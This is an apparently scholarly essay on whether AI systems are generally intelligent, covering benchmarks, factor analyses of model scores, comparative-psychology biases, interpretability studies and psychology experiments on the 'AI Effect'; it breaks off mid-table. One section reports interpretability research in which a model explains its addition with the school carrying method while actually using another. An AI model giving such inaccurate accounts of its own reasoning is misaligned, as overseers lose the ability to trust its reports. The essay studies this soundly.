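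Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports objects that the oracle chose to wait for questions, whereas a language model has no aims of its own. On this view, real generality includes working out what is worth doing when nobody has set a task. The objection resembles Mudd's claim that intelligence includes choosing goals, and whether to accept it depends partly on how we define "intelligence". Language models' lack of aims may also have less to do with the technology than it seems. Another commenter points out that companies have good reason not to sell a product that develops unpredictable goals, and that researchers have already experimented with agents that set their own.

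Chen and colleagues treat slow learning the same way, comparing slow and fast learners of chess. Elisa Freschi replies that the gap between a baby and a language model is far larger, and suggests that the baby recognises a pattern while the model relies on sheer quantity. The chess comparison works for a finished skill, but it doesn't show how either player would cope with an unfamiliar game. A machine that needs vast amounts of practice may do much worse with one than its results in familiar subjects suggest.

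### The third tier

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' assessment of AI's record on open mathematical problems is out of date, because in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of those problems. They had given little weight to the problems that models had solved by early 2026, many of which came from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. They thought the solutions mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had looked at them.

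AI has therefore reached the third tier in mathematics, unless "revolutionary" requires a new theory and not just the answer to an old question. Hassabis has proposed a test that does require a new theory, which The Free Press Journal reports in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. Chen and colleagues call this tier superhuman because almost no human would pass such a test, so a machine that failed it could still have general intelligence.

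### Ten abilities, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to turn the comparison with people into a score. They count a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through more than a century of factor analysis, the statistical method Spearman began. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. The paper gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities and describes tasks to test the narrow skills within them.

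| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Developers have released many stronger models since, so the totals are out of date, but the table still shows that a total can hide large differences between abilities. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. It can keep a long text available during a conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides the missing ability. They warn that a system could score 90 in total and still have a form of amnesia.

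Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could count as generally intelligent. At least one human case suggests that it could. Henry Molaison, an American whose brain surgery in 1953 left him almost unable to form lasting memories, still scored above average on an IQ test. His memory loss left him needing constant care, but few people would say that he had no general intelligence.

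*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for the absence of another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It falls to zero if any score is zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero and the measure would show none of the improvement between them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. Some of their weights are odd. Skill with a pointer, which one could test by counting the circles someone draws with a mouse in 20 seconds, earns one point, compared with two for knowledge of science.

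Decades of research show what psychological tests measure in people, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this research doesn't establish that the tests measure the same thing in machines. For example, a person asked to repeat a list of digits they have just heard must hold it in mind, so the length they can manage indicates the capacity of their working memory. A language model can refer back to the list in the text it is processing, more like a person reading the digits off a card.

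Hendrycks and colleagues call the models' abilities "jagged", but a profile is jagged only relative to a scale, and full marks in every row of theirs describe an accomplished human. If ten points in each row stood for what GPT-5 can do, an educated adult would have the jagged profile, with a very high score for remembering last week and a low one for knowledge across all academic subjects. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes systems that beat people at advanced mathematics yet sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, and that answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with it in another. The first contrast depends on a human scale, because problems that are easy for people may be hard for machines, as Moravec's paradox warns. But answering only one of two equivalent wordings correctly is a fault by any standard.

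### From under 1 per cent to 100

The tests in Chollet's ARC series are meant to measure how well a system handles something new. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the games, while the best models in March scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

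That score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, below the 79 per cent scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. One of the commenters on Leiter Reports had asked what the "it" is when people ask whether an AI is intelligent, since companies decide where one system ends and the next begins. The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's scores on the two setups makes this a practical question. The standard setup is fairer if the machine under test is the model alone, but the adapted setup may be fairer if the machine includes the software a customer would use, just as people aren't disqualified for doing arithmetic with a pencil.

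Scores also rose on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 per cent. After o3's result, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, called the low score clear evidence that the best models fell far short of human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not have been evidence that they had reached it.

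The two statements can't both be strictly true, because if failing a test makes a hypothesis less likely, passing must make it more likely. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose someone gives a system a 50 per cent chance of having general intelligence, and expects it to pass 95 per cent of the time if it does and 60 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A failure lowers the probability of general intelligence to 11 per cent, while a pass raises it only to 61. The 60 per cent figure matters most, and it probably rises as a test gets older, because developers learn what kind of puzzle to prepare for. If so, the best evidence from ARC-AGI-3 about how models handle the unfamiliar came in its first weeks. Still, every model failed at games of this kind in March, and the best models now learn most of them.

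The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects instead of puzzles and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had objected that test scores had little to do with real work, citing low returns from AI in business. These figures answer that objection, though test scores were a poor guide to real work in 2025 and the best agent still fails to match a professional on more than half of the projects.

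### What a human score means

A human baseline is the score that people get on a test. Researchers collect it in several ways, so "human level" means something different on each test. IQ tests use a large sample of people chosen to represent the population. ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two members of the public solved within two attempts. The Remote Labor Index uses work done by professionals. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 points stands for an ideal, someone who has mastered every area on their list, and not for a typical graduate.

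A panel of people can score much higher than its average member. If ten people each try 100 puzzles, and each person has a 60 per cent chance of solving any given one, the chance that fewer than two of them solve a particular puzzle is about 0.2 per cent. The panel would therefore meet the rule of two solvers on almost all the puzzles, although its members averaged only 60. Real people tend to get stuck on the same hard puzzles, so a real panel would score lower, but still above its members' average. A machine that scored 70 could be far below "the human score" of 100 and still beat most of the people on the panel.

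The Remote Labor Index compares machines with specialists, each working in their own trade. An architect who also had to complete the animation projects would probably score badly, so an agent that scores 41.3 per cent may already be more versatile than any one person. A score of 100 per cent is also the wrong target for human level. If a second, equally good professional repeated every project and judges called a fraction t of the pairs equal, the second professional would win half of the rest and score t + (1 − t)/2. That score would be 60 per cent if a fifth of the pairs were ties, and close to 100 per cent if the judges hardly ever found a difference. How close 41.3 per cent is to human level therefore depends on how a second professional would have scored.

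People and machines also seldom take a test under the same conditions. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) uses several tests, one of which has 10,042 questions. A model can answer them all without tiring, but a person would lose concentration long before the end, so human scores have to come from shorter sessions, often with participants who have little reason to try hard. Some differences favour people, since a volunteer who has never seen a particular type of puzzle can still draw on a lifetime of playing games.

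One commenter on Leiter Reports wants tests to match resources too, by asking whether a machine performs as well as a human who uses the same energy and space. Without such a condition, the commenter says, we are comparing a cannonball with a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. This would be a good measure of efficiency, but it is less suitable as a condition for intelligence, since nobody would think less of a mathematician's proofs because she used twice as much energy as her colleagues.

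The law professor and philosopher Brian Leiter reports that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes act on policy views that they leave out of their written opinions, and the models learn from those opinions. A commenter replies that the models lack knowledge, not intelligence. This seems right, since a brilliant student with the same books would make the same mistake. But a test that scored agreement with judges would count the mistake as lower ability.

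### A common factor among machines

Machines can also be compared with people by how their scores on different tests correlate, which doesn't require a human baseline. Spearman found that boys who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 among people. A single factor accounted for 66 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 40 to 50 per cent for g among people.

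Some of the extra strength of the correlations comes from the length of the tests, because longer tests contain less random error. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their set also had no spatial tasks, so it was narrower than a good IQ test. Partly for that reason, they avoid the label "artificial general intelligence" and use "artificial general ability" instead.

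Later studies have found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests. The number of further factors varies more between studies. Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the first such study, of 29 models, found three factors, the largest of which explained only 33 per cent of the variance the tests shared. Another study found eight, using a rule that keeps more factors.

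A common factor can arise without any common ability. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow. Models similarly improve over time. Suppose that release date explained three quarters of the variance in scores on every test and the rest was independent luck. Any two tests would then correlate at 0.75, slightly more than Ilić and Gignac's average, even if nothing else connected performance on them.

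Researchers can check this by removing the effect of date and repeating the analysis. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did so for 19 models on five tests, and the first factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 versions of recent models on 12 tests, including four that imitate paid work, and the share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With so few models, however, the true fall in Zhu's analysis could be anywhere from zero to about 33 points. Date therefore probably explains part of the factor but not all of it. The rest could reflect a shared ability, or only that some companies spend more on training or use better data.

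Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened since developers began training models specifically to reason. The factor's share was 92 per cent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among four later ones. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. When he added the new models to the older ones, the share stayed above 90 per cent.

Another of his findings is weaker than it looks. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative, and the average was −0.24. He took this as a sign that general ability hides trade-offs between specialised ones. But his five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its standardised scores. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on some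 tests has to be below it on others. If the remainders vary equally across tests, this alone gives an average correlation of −1/4, whatever the models' abilities.

Zhu's results offer weaker evidence that a single score leaves something out. The four work tests did not form a separate factor, but three factors predicted the scores of models left out of the estimation slightly better than a single average did. On the work tests, the average predicted 77 per cent of the variance and the three factors predicted 81 per cent. The improvement disappeared under some other statistical methods.

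If the factor is real, it describes differences between models, as g describes differences between people. Gignac and a colleague have proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to this pattern of correlations, not to a level of ability. A group of very weak models could then show general intelligence. This is consistent with psychology, where g appears among people of low ability as well as high, but Chen and colleagues and their critics are not arguing about general intelligence in this sense.

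Jagged abilities and a dominant common factor can occur together, and in language models they seem to. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics, and 10, 15 and 20 at labelling the parts of an animal in a picture. Commenters on Leiter Reports say models did badly at this kind of labelling in early 2026. The correlation between the two tests is exactly 1, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models' scores on each test, yet all three models are much better at mathematics than at labelling.

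Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a cause, meaning a single capacity that makes scores rise together. In machines, the regularity could come from size, shared training data or a common design. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. Even if people and models each had a single underlying capacity, the two capacities might not be the same. To put people and models on one scale, researchers would have to give both groups the same questions and check that people and models of equal overall ability were equally likely to get each one right. A question that required multiplying two ten-digit numbers mentally would probably fail that check.

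## How machines, people and animals do what they do

A person and a machine might use different methods even if they answered every question on a test equally well. Psychologists faced this problem long before there were machines to test, because animals and babies can't explain how they solve a task. Better experiments have sometimes overturned conclusions drawn from an early success or failure.

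### A clever horse and a hidden box

In the early 1900s a horse in Germany, Clever Hans, seemed to do arithmetic. If someone asked him for 14 plus 12, he tapped his hoof 26 times. He convinced many scientists, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans couldn't add, but he was extremely good at reading human faces, and he had learned to stop tapping when questioners gave a slight, unconscious signal that he had reached the right number.

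Some tests have led psychologists to underestimate what babies know. Jean Piaget found that babies under about eight months don't reach for a toy once someone has covered it, and he concluded that they don't know it still exists. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and two colleagues tried a test that required no reaching. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards until it hid a box, then seem to pass through the box. They looked longer at this than at a screen that stopped when it reached the box, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to be in the way. Psychologists still disagree about what longer looking means, but they can no longer treat a baby's failure to reach for a hidden toy as proof that the baby doesn't know it exists.

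The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced terms for this distinction in 1965, calling the underlying capacity competence and what someone does on a particular occasion performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines the terms without presupposing a human kind of knowledge. There, performance is how closely behaviour meets the standard for success at a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Clever Hans performed well without any competence in arithmetic, while Piaget's babies may have had a competence that their reaching didn't reveal.

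Machines can succeed for the wrong reason too. Mitchell describes an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. As a control, researchers gave it the questions without the diagrams, and it still did well. Something in the wording of the questions was enough to indicate the right answers.

### When a failure misleads

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily discount a language model's successes but seldom its failures. One resulting bias, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something incidental may have caused the failure. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two. Hu and Frank found that models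 often scored higher when probabilities were compared. Some models therefore follow the rule but do badly when asked to judge sentences by it, like people who speak grammatically but can't explain grammar.

Comparisons between people and machines can mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. In one experiment, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences.

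Language models can solve puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but they do worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Mitchell and a colleague concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The researchers who had reported the original success replied that the scrambled version requires counting letters, which models do badly. This kind of defence could excuse any failure, so it needs to be tested. If the researchers are right, a model that can run a small counting program should solve the scrambled puzzles. If it still fails, counting was not the main obstacle.

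The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf identify is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be a real or general ability, however good the results. They imagine a network that has learned a general procedure for addition different from ours. They would call it competent because it could handle new sums, but they would not say the same of a huge table of memorised answers. Chen and colleagues also accused their critics of anthropocentric bias, but Millière and Rathkopf's account is more precise because they specify what a non-human method has to do to count as competence.

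### Comparisons with an idealised human

A comparison can also be wrong about the humans in it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated view of what people can do. His *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that critics examine a machine's performance closely but pay little attention to how researchers choose and score the human performance it is compared with. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a critic using grammar tests may expect a network to be almost perfect before crediting it with humanlike competence, yet ignore the grammatical mistakes that people make.

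In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner finds this bias in four common complaints about neural networks: that they need too much data, break easily, can't be understood, and exploit loopholes instead of learning real solutions. For language models, the complaint about data is the hardest to dismiss. By about age 13, a child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. Children also learn from sight and touch, and evolution may have given them a head start, but this explains the gap in language without removing it.

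People also make the opposite mistake of perceiving a mind behind fluent text on too little evidence, much as they see faces in clouds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this. People may do it even when they know the text came from a computer.

To avoid both mistakes, Mitchell proposes treating AI as an "alien" intelligence and studying it as psychologists study animals and infants. She thinks that language models learn and reason very differently from people, even though they are trained on human writing. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she warns that exams designed for people don't account for a system that can memorise vast amounts of text and exploit shortcuts. She recommends running control experiments, testing new variations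 of each question, studying failures closely and trying to look inside the system. She also wants independent groups to repeat one another's experiments, which she says AI researchers seldom do.

In July 2026 she gave an example of what such probing can reveal. A language model can write a coherent short story and then fail, in odd ways, to answer questions about it. Someone who saw only the answers might not guess that the model could write a story, but testing only its writing would lead to an overestimate of how well it grasps what it wrote.

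### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a real example of what Millière and Rathkopf imagined, a machine that adds in its own way. Researchers looked for "features" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular ideas, and traced how these influenced one another. They wanted to know how the model completed "36+59=" without writing out any steps. It might have memorised the answer or carried digits as children learn to do at school.

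To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the answer and, in parallel, works out its last digit. On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate could be off by as much as four in either direction and still lead to the right answer.

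The last-digit path relies on a small memorised table, much as people memorise that 6 and 9 make 15. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, compared with 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps to predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, it helps to predict the year of publication, because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which shows that the model uses the feature to get the answer and that it isn't just active at the same time.

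The model has some real ability to add, but it may not be the same ability as a schoolchild's. Carrying works one column at a time, so it extends to numbers of any length. A model that relied only on an estimate and a last digit would need an estimate within four of the right answer, even when adding numbers in the millions. Both methods work equally well for 36 and 59 but fail on different sums, which is the best reason to care how a system gets its answers. In practice, people who carry in their heads also lose track after a few digits, and both people and models can add longer numbers by writing down the steps.

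When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do the calculations without such guidance. People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Still, a person who has just carried a 1 can usually say so, while the model described carrying correctly but had used a different method.

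Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may distort what they capture. Research on other models also found unfamiliar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral. They propose that the models add by rotation, somewhat like moving a clock hand. On a dial with ten marks, turning six marks and then nine more ends at 5, the last digit of 15. The research company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

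### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn from a machine whose methods differ from theirs. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that it still developed internal counterparts of many human chess concepts. This may be because the game itself makes some ideas useful to any strong player.

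Other networks seem to move away from human concepts as they process a chess position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines one that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy falls to between 50 and 65 per cent.

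In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They compared the continuations AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched its internal values for patterns that separated the two. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improve, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

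Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the experiment. They first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any description of the concepts, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
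|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published total for the fourth player's second round is 15, but the stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 16. If 16 is right, the four players together went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

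In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move and developed a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed, so White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

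The results are encouraging, but the experiment lacked a control like Pfungst's. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, or that the later puzzles may have been easier. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The experiment was also small. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight rises in ten changes would happen about one time in 18. And because the researchers discarded concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn, the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn.

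### Seven differences, and how many remain

In *Epistemological Fault Lines*, Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages and claim that language models, however large, differ fundamentally from people at every stage.

| Stage | People | Language models, as claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects and situations | Cut text into tokens |
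| Experience | Remember events and grasp how objects and minds behave | Have only statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Follow correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Have something at stake | Have nothing at stake |

The contrast between machine and human parsing compares different stages of processing. Cutting text into tokens is only a model's first step, just as the human eye first turns a scene into separate signals from millions of cells. The later steps matter more. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to computer code that draws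 eyes. A system that only divided up strings of characters would have no basis for treating these alike.

The claim that language models "lack metacognition entirely" was already doubtful when the paper appeared in December 2025. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar people and things suppress this response. The model names Michael Jordan's sport but declines to name one for an unknown person, Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess. The mechanism also fails without intervention, for instance when a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person. So the model has a crude and fallible signal of whether it has the information to answer. It must still produce another token, but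 that token can be the start of a statement that it doesn't know.

The evidence that AI models understand causes is more mixed. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas as an intermediate step. Researchers replaced that representation with one of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This rules out recall of a memorised answer, but it doesn't show that the model understands causes. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test because players have to discover what their own actions do. The best models now learn most of these games, which is hard to explain if they can only follow correlations in text. But success in small games doesn't guarantee sound causal judgement in medicine or politics.

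Many newer systems also accept images and sound, which narrows the difference in grounding. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this access to the world derivative because the models don't explore it with a body. Developers have since used related models to control robots, so this limit applies to particular systems rather than to the technology as a whole. Memory has improved less. Software can save notes for a model to read later, but reading about an event is different from remembering it, just as Henry Molaison could have read a diary without remembering the day it described.

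Differences in motivation and value may last longest, because greater ability doesn't remove them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that rewarding a model for good answers only adjusts its tendencies and gives it no goals of its own. This argument needs more support, because natural selection also shaped human desires by favouring some behaviours over others, and people's desires are still their own. But a doctor who makes a bad mistake can lose their career, and nothing comparable happens to a model. This is a good reason to keep a person responsible for a diagnosis, though it doesn't make the model's diagnosis less accurate.

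Quattrociocchi and colleagues also warn of "Epistemia", a condition in which people accept a plausible answer without evaluating it and so feel they know something they haven't worked out for themselves. This warning doesn't depend on the seven differences, because people could become just as passive if they relied on a machine that reasoned exactly as they do, or on a very confident human expert.

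### A space of possible minds

A comparison based on seven stages of human judgement can show only what machines lack. If the list were based on what language models do, it might include keeping a whole book available at once and conversing in dozens of languages, and people would be the ones lacking abilities.

In a 1984 essay, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed mapping the different combinations of capacities that systems can have, to avoid favouring either side. He saw many divisions between these combinations, so he rejected both a single sharp boundary between things with minds and things without, and a smooth scale from less mind to more. Klowden and Tao's image of planets of intelligence similarly moves humans from the centre.

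The horse Clever Hans could read people's faces but couldn't add. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add, but its explanation of how it adds is wrong. AlphaZero plans many moves ahead in chess but can't hold a conversation. We can still rank them on any single task, and one system could in principle beat another on every task. But there is no reason to expect each new system to fit on a single scale with humans at the top, or to develop through human-like stages.

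Researchers searching for capacities such as memory, planning and understanding still have to begin with people, because those words got their meaning largely from people. Millière and Rathkopf borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for categories that guide a search without setting conditions that everything found must meet. Like functionalists, they also want to leave physical make-up out of the definitions. If remembering required brain cells by definition, no experiment could find memory in a computer. Human performance is also the right standard for some practical questions, such as whether a machine can safely take over a particular person's work.

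The categories used to describe human mental abilities may have to change for language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku has some internal signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but it apparently has little access to how it adds. Psychologists might call both abilities metacognition in a person, but it may be more useful to study them separately in a language model.

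## Experiments and surveys on what people count as human

Psychologists have begun to study how AI affects people's idea of what makes someone human. In most experiments, participants read a short text about AI or watch a video of a robot and then answer questions about people. Some results conflict, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

### The AI Effect

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, social psychologists at Stanford University, became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people discussing such milestones often sounded defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do. They wondered whether people were changing the criteria for being human as AI advanced, as some critics say AI researchers do for intelligence.

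Researchers listed 20 human traits. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI: computation, logic, language, communication, memory, following rules, making forecasts, recognising faces, and sensing heat and sound. They expected people to see the other ten as distinctively human: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, desires, a personality and relationships, being moral, being spiritual, feeling happy and feeling love. They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The gap between humans and AI was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.

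In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various traits were to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential than the tree readers did. Santoro and Monin named this the AI Effect.

The researchers ran further experiments to test other explanations, and the five studies together had 5,111 participants. One experiment tested whether thinking of any non-human thing in human terms would produce the effect, and another tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, merely mentioning advances in AI raised the ratings.

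Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the traits humans share with AI, but people didn't. Those who had just read about AI considered logic to be as essential to being human as the tree readers did. In effect, they treated logic as essential without requiring it to be unique to humans, whereas Aristotle's method would discard any trait that humans turned out to share.

But the 200 people who rated capabilities put humans ahead of AI on all 20 traits, even computation. If the later participants thought the same, they had little reason to feel that machines had overtaken them at anything. Santoro and Monin add, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that the experiments took place in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. The experiments therefore don't show how people's view of a trait changes once they believe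 machines are better at it.

### Threats to a group's identity

Santoro and Monin based their prediction on social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s to explain conflict between human groups. According to the theory, people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and want their group to compare well with others. They face a distinctiveness threat when the difference between their group and another seems to be disappearing.

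People whose group compares badly with another can compete with that group or leave their own. But people can't leave the human species, and few expect to beat computers at arithmetic. They can still change the comparison, which psychologists call social creativity. For example, residents of a town that always loses to its neighbour at chess might take more pride in their football team, or decide that chess was never important. Santoro and Monin had expected to find both responses. The AI Effect resembles the new pride in football.

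In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report finding the response that Santoro and Monin had missed. They ran three experiments with a total of 920 people in China, focusing on two sides of the mind that psychologists often distinguish. Agency is the capacity to think and act, and includes planning, communication and self-control. Experience is the capacity to feel, and includes hunger, fear and desire.

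In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1, "more essential for robots", to 7, "more essential for humans". The second experiment repeated the comparison between capable and simple robots and added questions about experience. In the third, everyone read about progress in robotics. Half then read that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency, and the other half read that it wasn't, because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different.

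| Experiment | What participants read | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | Robots have high agency | 4.65 | |
| | Nothing | 5.01 | |
| | Robots have low agency | 5.20 | |
| 2 (350 people) | Robots have high agency | 4.85 | 6.12 |
| | Robots have low agency | 5.27 | 6.19 |
| 3 (330 people) | Robots' agency is like ours | 4.63 | 6.21 |
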